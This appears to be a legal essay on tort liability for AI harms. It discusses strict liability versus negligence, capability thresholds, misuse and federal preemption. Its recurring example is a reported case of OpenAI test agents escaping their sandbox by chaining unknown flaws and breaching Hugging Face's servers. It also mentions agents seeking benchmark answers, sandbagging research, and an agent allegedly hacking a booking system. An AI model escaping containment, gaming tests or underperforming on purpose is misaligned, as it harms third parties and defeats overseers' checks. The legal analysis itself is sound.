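Hugging Face's best argument builds on Judge Posner's point that acrylonitrile does not corrode a sound tank car. OpenAI's agents in effect corroded their container. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A model that is good at finding such flaws will be good at finding them in its own sandbox, so the danger grows with the capability being tested.

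OpenAI could answer that imperfect containment is dangerous only if nobody is monitoring it. It had software that flags suspicious plans in a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on the tests involved. By its own account, the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

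The company produced these figures itself, after studying the incident. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the alarm in June. Even so, the evidence suggests that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented this break-in. OpenAI left its filters off to measure the model's full ability, but that was no reason to leave the monitoring off too, since an alarm would not have made the model worse at hacking.

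Safeguards that make escape attempts a hundred times rarer may still leave a serious risk if a company runs enough tests. Suppose an agent tries to break out on one task in ten without safeguards and one in a thousand with them. One run through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would produce about 90 attempts without safeguards and about one with them. If the company repeated the run daily, it would still face roughly one attempt a day, although most might fail. Adding the safeguards would probably be enough to avoid liability in negligence, whereas strict liability would also give the company a reason to consider running fewer tests.

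A court that followed *New Meadows*, the Washington gas case, would not count one failed attempt a day against OpenAI, because it would ask only whether care had reduced a high risk to an ordinary one. A court that followed *Klein*, the fireworks case, would ask whether any real risk remained, and OpenAI could lose.

Because the 2010 test assumes reasonable care by everyone involved, a court would also have to look at Hugging Face and its users. Whoever left the login credentials exposed may have been careless, which helps OpenAI. But if no reasonable company would have found the unknown flaws in time, the risk they created remained even though Hugging Face took care.

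OpenAI's admissions would therefore help it against a strict liability claim but hurt it in negligence. It conceded that early warning signs should have triggered a faster response and that the incident "should never have occurred". Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. If they do, Hugging Face could probably prove negligence and would hardly need strict liability, which is the reason courts have given for refusing it.

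Henson's main example has the same weakness. She applies the six factors to a widely used tool that selects patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She argues that its use could qualify as abnormally dangerous, partly because reasonable care cannot remove the risk. But a developer could have looked for this bias by comparing how ill the selected and rejected patients were. Although the bias did serious harm, the fact that this test would reveal it suggests that the developer failed to take reasonable care, rather than that such care could not remove the risk.

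The case for strict liability would be stronger if the developer had done everything that current science allows. Weil imagines a model that could help someone attack a city's power grid, whose developer uses the best available safeguards and finds that they may not be enough. He thinks the responsible choice may be not to deploy it. Ramakrishnan, who believes a jury can already find such a release negligent, would see less need for a strict rule here. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

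### Common usage and the spread of capabilities

Using a chatbot is a common activity, but training a frontier model is not, because very few companies can afford it. Weil considers both training and deploying frontier models clearly uncommon, "at least with current technology", because of the computing power they need.

There is a strong case that training advanced AI is not in common usage. Deployment is less certain, because a court could count either the companies that run the models or the people who use them. California's court counted fumigators rather than the people whose buildings needed fumigating. The Illinois court in the fireworks case counted the spectators, and by that method a popular AI service would be in common usage even if only five companies could provide it. Internal testing of the kind OpenAI did is uncommon by either method.

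OpenAI warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If thousands of businesses and hobbyists then run such models, a developer could argue that the activity has become common. Under the third Restatement, common usage would end strict liability just as more people were creating the danger. Shavell criticizes the common-usage rule for exempting dangerous activities because they are popular, and his criticism would be especially strong here.

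A plaintiff could reply that owning a capable model is different from using it dangerously. Farmers commonly keep fertiliser that could be made into a bomb, but few set off explosives. Similarly, many people might run a model that can hack, while only a few laboratories turn off the safeguards on hundreds of agents and set them to attack software. This reply works against a laboratory that runs such tests, but it is less helpful against a company that only released the model, since by then many similar models would have been released.

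Developers may also argue that restraining one company achieves little when others offer the same capability. That could justify legislation covering the whole industry, but it would not excuse OpenAI in this case. Its agents broke into Hugging Face and caused the loss, even if another company's agents might have done the same later.

Henson would remove common usage from the test. Her medical tool shows why she might want to, because its wide use counts against her even though it also puts more patients at risk. No state court has to accept the change, but states that still use the six factors can already give common usage little weight.

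### Location and value to the community

In those states, a judge could also consider where the activity takes place. Henson would drop this factor too, presumably because software has no obvious location. But an AI test's connection to the outside world matters much as distance from houses does in blasting. OpenAI ran its hacking tests on machines that could reach the internet through another program. If a company could run such tests at reasonable cost on a network with no outside connection, a court might find the connected network an inappropriate place for them.

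The factor on value to the community would favour OpenAI. The test was meant to find out how dangerous the models were and what safeguards they needed before release. Companies also need capable models for defence. OpenAI argues that such models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the break-in.

The best answer to this is the point from *Spano* that an activity's usefulness does not settle who should pay for the damage. A test can be well worth running even if the company running it has to compensate the people it harms. Weil argues similarly that if the benefits of AI exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at nearly the same pace while paying for the harm.

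### Porcaro's argument and the problem of physical harm

Porcaro notes that developers themselves describe their models as becoming better at hacking and their guardrails as always imperfect. Because some danger to computer systems will therefore remain whatever developers do, he concludes that courts should treat the technology as ultrahazardous. Under that rule, the company hosting the model and the person using it might both be liable, and the victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

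His description of the risk is too weak for the legal test, which requires a high risk to remain even after reasonable care. Driving, gas distribution and electricity all carry some risk that nobody can fully remove, and courts apply negligence to all of them. He also calls the OpenAI case a perfect example because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards, but this is stronger evidence that the company was careless than that care would have failed.

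He is more persuasive about the difficulty of proving negligence. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the incident, including extracts from its agents' reasoning, but a victim of a more secretive company might never learn which alarms its staff had ignored. Courts could apply *res ipsa loquitur*, as Minnesota's did in the gas-main case, or follow *Siegler* and treat the loss of evidence as a reason for strict liability.

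Porcaro concedes that the doctrine is built around physical harm, which would probably defeat any claim by Hugging Face. The company lost control of servers, had private code copied and had to investigate and repair its systems, but its machines were apparently undamaged. The railway in the acrylonitrile case also sued for the cost of a clean-up, but in that case a poisonous chemical had soaked into its land.

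A court could accept that testing such models creates a risk of physical harm and still reject Hugging Face's claim, because the company suffered a different kind of harm. That objection would not apply if the agents had searched for answers on a hospital's network, shut down the system that held its drug orders, and caused a patient's death. The patient's family would have a physical injury and no criminal to blame for it, but they would still have to show that the risk was high even with reasonable care. The example is plausible, because the advocacy groups allege that AI agents have already gained access to an Australian government healthcare database.

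Porcaro thinks the doctrine could extend to cyberattacks that lead to physical harm. This would be a small change, since a death is a physical injury whether a rock or a computer failure causes it. Covering pure data theft would be a much larger change, which he suggests state legislatures could make.

### Whether tort theory allows a separate rule for AI

In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Boston College Law Review), Henderson (2026) argues against strict liability for AI as a category because AI activities are too varied. An AI-enabled treadmill, for example, does not pose the same danger as an AI demolition robot. He thinks negligence and products liability are flexible enough to handle most new harms, with special legislation for potential catastrophes and insurance for losses that tort law does not cover. His most ambitious claim is that no current theory of tort law could justify one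 system of liability for AI and another for everything else.

The variety of AI activities is a strong objection to a single rule for all of them. It is a weaker objection to the ultrahazardous doctrine, which already separates dangerous activities from safe ones. A court could apply strict liability to a demolition robot and negligence to a treadmill. It would not be creating a special system for AI if it also applied strict liability to a human demolition crew using explosives. Abraham and Sharkey also favour different rules for different uses.

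Several scholars offer a theory of the kind Henderson says is missing. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, bases liability on a wrong common to blasting and algorithms, in which someone who owes other people care hands the task to a thing that cannot care about them. On this view, the delegation wrongs the victim even when it is efficient and low-risk. But the theory is too broad for the ultrahazardous test. It would seem to cover the treadmill as well as the demolition robot, and it makes the size of the risk almost irrelevant.

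Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* argues from incentives that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault, partly because they can prevent accidents at lower cost than consumers, who respond poorly to the threat of loss. This liability would be broader than the ultrahazardous doctrine because it would not depend on exceptional danger. In a case about a belt-buckle gun, Oregon's Supreme Court refused to treat a similar theory as a sufficient reason for strict liability.

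The idea also has support beyond a few dissenters. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, writes that mainstream tort theory supports strict enterprise liability for companies that distribute AI commercially, because it will usually be infeasible for victims to prove negligence or a defect. He criticises that theory as biased towards strict liability. He may be right, but his criticism implies that influential theories support such a rule. Henderson's claim that no theory could justify it is therefore hard to sustain, though his doubts about a rule for every AI product remain reasonable.

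### Suits and bills that could settle the question

Porcaro calls it "a matter of time" before someone asks a court to treat AI as ultrahazardous, perhaps after a data breach or a scam. The advocacy groups' suit, filed in San Francisco, may not settle whether AI meets that test. It concerns the Hugging Face incident among others, but it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and seeks a court order rather than damages. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as freezing the companies' models. A judge could grant or refuse that order without deciding whether a careful developer is liable when its model injures someone.

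Hugging Face could raise the issue by suing OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead praised OpenAI's help with investigating the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. The state's investigation could uncover evidence of carelessness, which would be more useful in a negligence claim than in a strict liability claim, where the defendant's care is irrelevant.

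Legislators may act before the courts do. In October 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Later that month, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposed three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

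*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill (described earlier), overstates how much existing law supports the bill. It describes catastrophic AI harm as exactly the kind of risk that the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous, but courts have refused strict liability for gas mains, power lines and handguns, all of which can kill. The bill does not depend on court precedent, though, because a legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous even if no court would have.

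## Deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough

A legislature could avoid much of the trouble with strict liability by limiting it to harm caused by an abnormally dangerous capability, such as designing a new pathogen. Negligence would still govern everything else, including the far more common injuries from bad advice or faulty code. Ramakrishnan considers but rejects this narrower rule, partly because he doubts that anyone can decide in a principled way which capabilities are abnormally dangerous.

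### Three hacking abilities

Ramakrishnan's test case is a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, and so could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage. If everyone agrees that this ability is abnormally dangerous, he asks, how should a court classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code?

He sees no deep conceptual difference between these abilities, only a difference in risk. A model that can attack a power company alone will generally do more harm than one that only finds flaws in complicated software, which in turn will do more harm than one that finds flaws in simple software. The greater the risk, the more careful the developer should be, and the better its reasons for release need to be. But a jury in a negligence case already weighs risks against reasons. He argues that anyone who writes a list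 of dangerous capabilities has to make the same comparison, only less openly.

Suppose the legislature lists only the ability to run an attack without human help. If the intruder in the hospital case asked the model to find a flaw in the hospital's records software and then wrote the attack himself, the family would have to prove negligence. Adding "finding flaws in sophisticated code" to the list would help the family, but the lawyers would then argue about whether the records software was sophisticated.

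A model that can run a whole attack can also find flaws, so the court would have to work out which ability the intruder used as well as which abilities the model had. It might be able to tell from the developer's logs, but there may be no logs if the intruder ran an open-weights model on his own computer.

The decision looks easier for pathogens, because few people have a legitimate need for a new one, but a statute's wording still matters. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors might one day use against antibiotic-resistant infections. A statute about "designing viruses" would cover that work unless it were narrowed to "designing pathogens that can infect people."

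### A line fixed in advance

Legislatures often set fixed cutoffs for dangers that vary by degree. The drink-driving limit is a blood-alcohol level of 0.05% in Utah and 0.08% in every other American state, although danger doesn't begin at exactly either figure. The federal government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that laboratories may hold only if they register. Officials had to weigh risks against benefits to write these rules, but courts don't repeat that weighing each time they apply them.

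Ramakrishnan is therefore right about where the line comes from, but that doesn't mean a jury should redraw it after every accident. A developer can check a model against a fixed line before releasing it, and a victim can prove that the model crossed the line without proving what a careful company would have done. Jurors who know that a patient died may also overestimate how predictable the death was, whereas a legislature decides before anyone knows who will be hurt. However, a fixed line will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

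*Why Negligence Dominates Tort* (2002) by James A. Henderson Jr., which Ramakrishnan cites, argues that judges cannot resolve disputes consistently if the boundaries of a strict liability rule are indeterminate. This objection is stronger against rules made by courts than against legislation. Maryland's highest court had this problem with cheap handguns and ended up with a list of factors. A legislature can set a numerical threshold or name an agency to keep a list up to date.

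The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on federal oversight rather than liability, shows how Congress might describe the dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as California's SB 53 and, like SB 53, covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also covers harm from a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or that gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available.

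An attack that a model carried out on its own would count if it did enough damage, while finding a flaw would count only if it amounted to help with a cyber weapon that people could not get publicly. The drafters therefore did not have to decide how sophisticated code must be.

Ramakrishnan could reply that the bill requires this weighing elsewhere. The largest developers must reduce catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that licensed auditors apply it instead of a jury.

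The phrase "not publicly available" could also exclude later models once a company publishes an open-weights model that gives the same help with cyber weapons, because that help is then arguably public. The drafters partly anticipated this, since a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model. But the bill doesn't repeat that condition where it describes help with weapons.

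Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer sometimes has good reason to release a model with a dangerous ability, because defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Better drafting would not answer this objection. He cites a 2024 statement by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that most security experts think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, but he treats the effect of AI as an open question. He also expects hacking ability to spread, and thinks a rule that ignores the benefits of release will look worse as it does. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open models from China would match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

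This is a drawback of strict liability, but, as in *Spano*, an activity's value does not determine who should pay for the damage it causes.

### Training compute

A legislature that wants a line has to decide what to measure. The easiest quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

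where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can do this sum before it starts training, and a plaintiff can check it later from the company's computing records.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the compute, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

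The FRONTIER Act would make this worse. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs that official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

A compute threshold is also easy to game. The developer in the example could cut its training text to 30 trillion tokens, which brings the total down to 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and probably makes the model only slightly less capable. It could train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Or it could split the work into several training runs and argue that no single run passes the threshold. The FRONTIER Act deals with some of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

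### Capability tests and the Kimi example

Results on capability tests come closer to what a legislature cares about, because they measure whether a model can perform dangerous tasks. But a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident. If those 198 are all impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 78%, and a statute with a threshold of 80% would never apply to anyone. A score can also be too high if a model looks for the answers instead of solving the tasks, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

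Developers can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without making the model much safer. They can give it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions, or train it to fail. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The models kept most of their general ability. A legal threshold would therefore need an outside tester who could fine-tune the model and try hard to bring out its full capabilities.

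Developers sometimes lower a model's score by removing part of the capability. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

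The model failed 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% it would have failed without Moonshot's design choice, but it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on general skill at writing and understanding software, which Moonshot presumably wanted to keep. A capability is thus partly a design choice, though this choice controlled the smaller part of it.

If a statute imposed strict liability above 85%, Moonshot's filtering would have moved the model below the threshold. The legislature might have wanted that result, since the company would have made a real change to escape liability. But a model that passes 81% of a hacking test can still do harm. Moonshot also published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the missing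 material back in. Testing only the released version would not show what the model could do after that training. A compute threshold would not have distinguished the two versions, because filtering the data probably changed the amount of training very little.

The example also weakens the contrast between capability-based and conduct-based liability. If developers can remove a dangerous skill cheaply, a victim can argue in an ordinary negligence suit that a company was careless to leave it in. Moonshot's filtering would be evidence that the precaution was available. The defendant would answer that most of the danger would have remained after filtering, making it harder for the victim to prove that filtering would have prevented the injury.

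### Developers' own thresholds

Frontier developers already set their own capability thresholds in their safety policies, which California and New York require the largest developers to publish. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a model in the "High" category for hacking if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or if it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The framework therefore puts two of the abilities that Ramakrishnan finds hard to separate, running an attack alone and finding serious flaws, in the same category.

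These thresholds depend on a company's judgment about its own model. The people making that judgment know the model best and draw on more evidence than any single test provides. But companies define their levels differently, so the law could treat two equally dangerous models differently. People could also easily disagree about what phrases like "reasonably hardened" mean.

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, or decide that its model falls just short. This risk is greatest if crossing the threshold makes the company strictly liable. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If that decision had also exposed Anthropic to strict liability, its lawyers would have had a reason to advise against it.

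The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their thresholds, describe how they use an outside party to assess the risk of exceeding them, and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to the policy. These requirements would help the public notice that a company had relaxed its standards, but would not prevent it from doing so.

### The size of the harm

A legislature can also base strict liability on how much damage a model has done. This avoids predictions about capability, and a developer cannot easily manipulate a death toll, but the rule treats similar victims very differently. Suppose a statute applies strict liability for all the deaths a model causes once there are 100, and a court values each death at $10 million. A careful developer whose model causes 99 deaths owes nothing, but one more death makes it liable for $1 billion. Both sides would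 spend heavily on disputes about whether the model caused the last few deaths.

The size of a harm also doesn't determine which rule should apply to it. Illinois bill SB 3444 covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage, as well as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from suits over such events if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A careless developer that had published those reports could therefore escape liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same figures but would hold developers liable even if they were careful.

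### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

That model bill, Tsalidis's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, combines three of these measures: compute, capability and harm.

The bill's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the bill as covering models trained with that much compute, but the text applies the number to the developer. This is better drafting than the summary suggests, because a company that has once done a large enough run cannot escape the bill by distilling its work into a smaller model. However, the bill exempts any company that has never done such a run, no matter how dangerous its models are. It also leaves unclear whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total for "a training run", so a developer near the threshold could try to stay under it by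 dividing its training.

The requirement that the model be capable of causing catastrophic harm would rarely matter in a lawsuit. Nobody can sue under the bill until a model has caused such harm, and plaintiffs who prove that it did have also proved that it was capable of doing so.

Under the ARCH Act, the hundred deaths that would trigger strict liability do not have to come from one event, because the bill adds up the deaths caused by all of a developer's models over any twelve months. Suppose a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives bad advice about drug doses, and 100 users die as a result within a year. The developer would be strictly liable for all the deaths, although no one hacked anything or designed a pathogen. Strict liability under the bill therefore depends mainly on the developer's size and the total harm, rather than on named capabilities.

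In the hospital case, the patient's family could sue under the bill if the same company's models caused at least 99 other deaths within the same twelve months, even if the attack on one hospital did not count as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The family might not know for months after the death that the total had been reached, and they would need evidence about people they had never met.

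The clause would bar a developer from defending itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had intentions of its own. California already bars the autonomy argument in ordinary suits. The clause would matter most in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, if it had been large enough to qualify, because the agents did things that OpenAI had not asked for. The clause does not mention crimes by people, so a developer could still argue that an intruder, rather than the model, caused the harm.

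Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, for five years after release. If Moonshot met the bill's other conditions, it would be liable for Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 2031, including for foreseeable harm from versions whose hacking skills other people had restored. Collecting damages from a company in China could be difficult.

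The five-year clause may protect developers of open-weight models more than its drafters intended. The bill's main rule covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. Courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one, so a judge could decide that only the five-year clause applies to open weights. A company that gave up control of its model would then face less liability than one that kept the model on its own servers.

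The clause is also badly worded. It applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term that the bill uses repeatedly but never defines. The intended term was probably "frontier AI model", and a court might read it that way, but a defendant with a billion dollars at stake would contest that reading. Similarly, the bill gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", although harm on that scale, such as a hundred deaths, is spread across many people. A sensible judge would let each victim sue for their own share of the harm, and a legislature could fix both problems in a sentence.

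The bill would bar developers from using their terms of service to force victims into arbitration, and from making business customers reimburse them for what they owe under it. It would not make accredited universities, users of a frontier model, or companies that only deploy one liable, though other law would still apply to them. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury.

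The bill would apply if the harm happened in the state or affected a resident. It would also apply if people could buy or use the model in the state, even if all the harm happened elsewhere. Most frontier models are available everywhere in the country, so one state could set the rule for catastrophes in the other 49. Developers would probably challenge the bill's reach on constitutional grounds.

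For harm below the bill's thresholds, Tsalidis (2026) proposes a companion model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would declare frontier models to be products, which would settle the dispute over whether they are products or services in any state that passed it. Victims would still have to prove a defect.

The Future of Life Institute published the ARCH Act on July 24, 2026, after most state legislatures had adjourned for the year. No legislature appears to have introduced it by early December, so the sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first real test of whether states take it up.

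### Whether Congress would override it

If a state passed the ARCH Act, federal law might override it (called preemption), depending on which bill Congress passes, if any.

The proposal that most threatens the ARCH Act is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ARCH Act would be an obvious candidate for preemption because it declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A court ruling that applied ordinary common law to an AI company might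 survive, because common law does not single out AI.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was narrower. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It supplies the text for one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

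Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits, and reporting incidents. It does not list liability for injuries. The bill also preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. The ARCH Act does target them, so that exception would not cover it, but Section 9 probably would not block it anyway because it requires no disclosure, audit or report.

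A developer would have two arguments left. The first is that section 9 covers any "requirement", and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a state's tort duties can be "requirements". This argument would be weak because the requirement must still concern one of the three areas. The better argument would be that strict liability frustrates the purpose of the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. Similarly, a developer could say that Congress wanted models on the market if their benefits outweighed their risks. But making a company pay for a disaster does not forbid it from releasing the model, and the drafters listed what they wanted to override without mentioning liability.

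*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the override would cover state liability law. If it did, and victims could not sue under the new federal duty, they could have fewer rights than they do now.

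Another Senate draft would replace state rules with federal ones that favor plaintiffs more. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would override state AI regulation and create federal claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The bill could displace a state's ARCH Act but give the state's residents a federal strict liability claim that does not require a hundred deaths.

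The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would be the least threatening of these bills. It would create a federal products liability claim and displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A state law giving victims an additional claim would probably not conflict with it.

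The White House wants a single national standard, and in its March 2026 framework it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. Developers would certainly call strict liability for catastrophes an undue burden, but the framework has no legal force. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the FRONTIER Act or any other bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

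## Harm done through other people's use of a model

Misuse is the hardest case for capability-based liability because someone other than the developer decides to cause the harm. A blasting contractor decides when and where to set off the dynamite, but in the hospital case the developer built a model that could break into networks, and the intruder decided to attack and picked the target. Making the developer pay requires a reason why the intruder's choice does not end the developer's responsibility.

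Use and misuse can be hard to tell apart. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Most law on misuse, though, concerns people who meant to do harm.

### When a crime breaks the chain

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway tank car derailed and spilled petrol in Louisville. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured someone nearby. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but other witnesses thought he had meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr was careless but not if he acted maliciously, because a railway did not have to anticipate a crime.

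Courts today are more likely to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the second Restatement, if conduct is negligent because it invites a certain kind of crime, the occurrence of that crime does not excuse the defendant. A hotel that gives room keys to anyone who asks cannot escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar. A developer that carelessly left out safeguards against the use of its model for hacking could hardly call a resulting break-in unforeseeable.

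This principle helps only a plaintiff who can prove carelessness. Under the second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable when a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct triggers the harm, but the rule does not include deliberate crime. In *Yukon Equipment*, Alaska's court extended strict liability to deliberate crime involving stored explosives, but courts mostly declined to do the same in handgun cases.

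Fertiliser is a closer comparison than guns because nearly everyone who buys it has a good use for it. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the buildings' owner sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that additives would have made their products harder to turn into a bomb. A federal appeal court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had already lost a similar suit, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which the court thought the bombing unforeseeable partly because such a bomb seemed complicated to make. An AI developer could cite both rulings, but the point about complexity would count against it if its model had made a difficult crime easy.

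Plaintiffs did better in the litigation over the attacks of September 11, 2001. Boeing argued that the hijackers' crimes broke the causal chain between the design of its cockpit doors and the deaths. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claims, because it was foreseeable that hijackers could get through an insecurely designed door.

The difference is that a cockpit door is meant to keep intruders out, whereas fertiliser is meant to feed crops. A model's monitoring and refusals are like the door, and its general skill with software is more like the fertiliser. The hospital patient's family would therefore do better to base their claim on a weak safeguard than on a dangerous capability, which would again make it a negligence claim.

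### Entrusting a model to a dangerous person

A supplier can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving something to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had drunk a bottle of whisky and a case of beer bought a rifle and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that the shop could be liable for selling him the rifle.

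The doctrine developed around physical objects, so a court would have to extend it to an online service. The family would then have a good claim if the developer had already caught the intruder asking for malware and left his account open, but a much weaker one if he had looked like any other customer. A company that monitors its customers closely will also have more of the knowledge that makes it liable, although one that deliberately avoids finding out may still be liable if it had "reason to know".

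Sometimes the danger comes from a whole class of buyers. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), a pellet from another child's slingshot blinded a boy in one eye. Michigan's Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the companies involved had been negligent in marketing slingshots directly to children. An AI company that advertised a model without safeguards on a forum for criminals would face a similar argument, but a company that sells to the general public would not.

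### Parts of someone else's product

Many companies build products on a model that another company trained. The rule on component parts protects the supplier of a sound part from liability when someone else puts it into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in the design that caused the harm.

California's Supreme Court applied similar limits in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on a Navy ship in the 1960s and died decades later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, which had originally contained asbestos parts. By the time he came aboard, the Navy had replaced those parts with ones from other companies. The court ruled for the manufacturers. They could have foreseen that someone would use asbestos with their equipment, but that alone did not make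 them liable for other companies' products.

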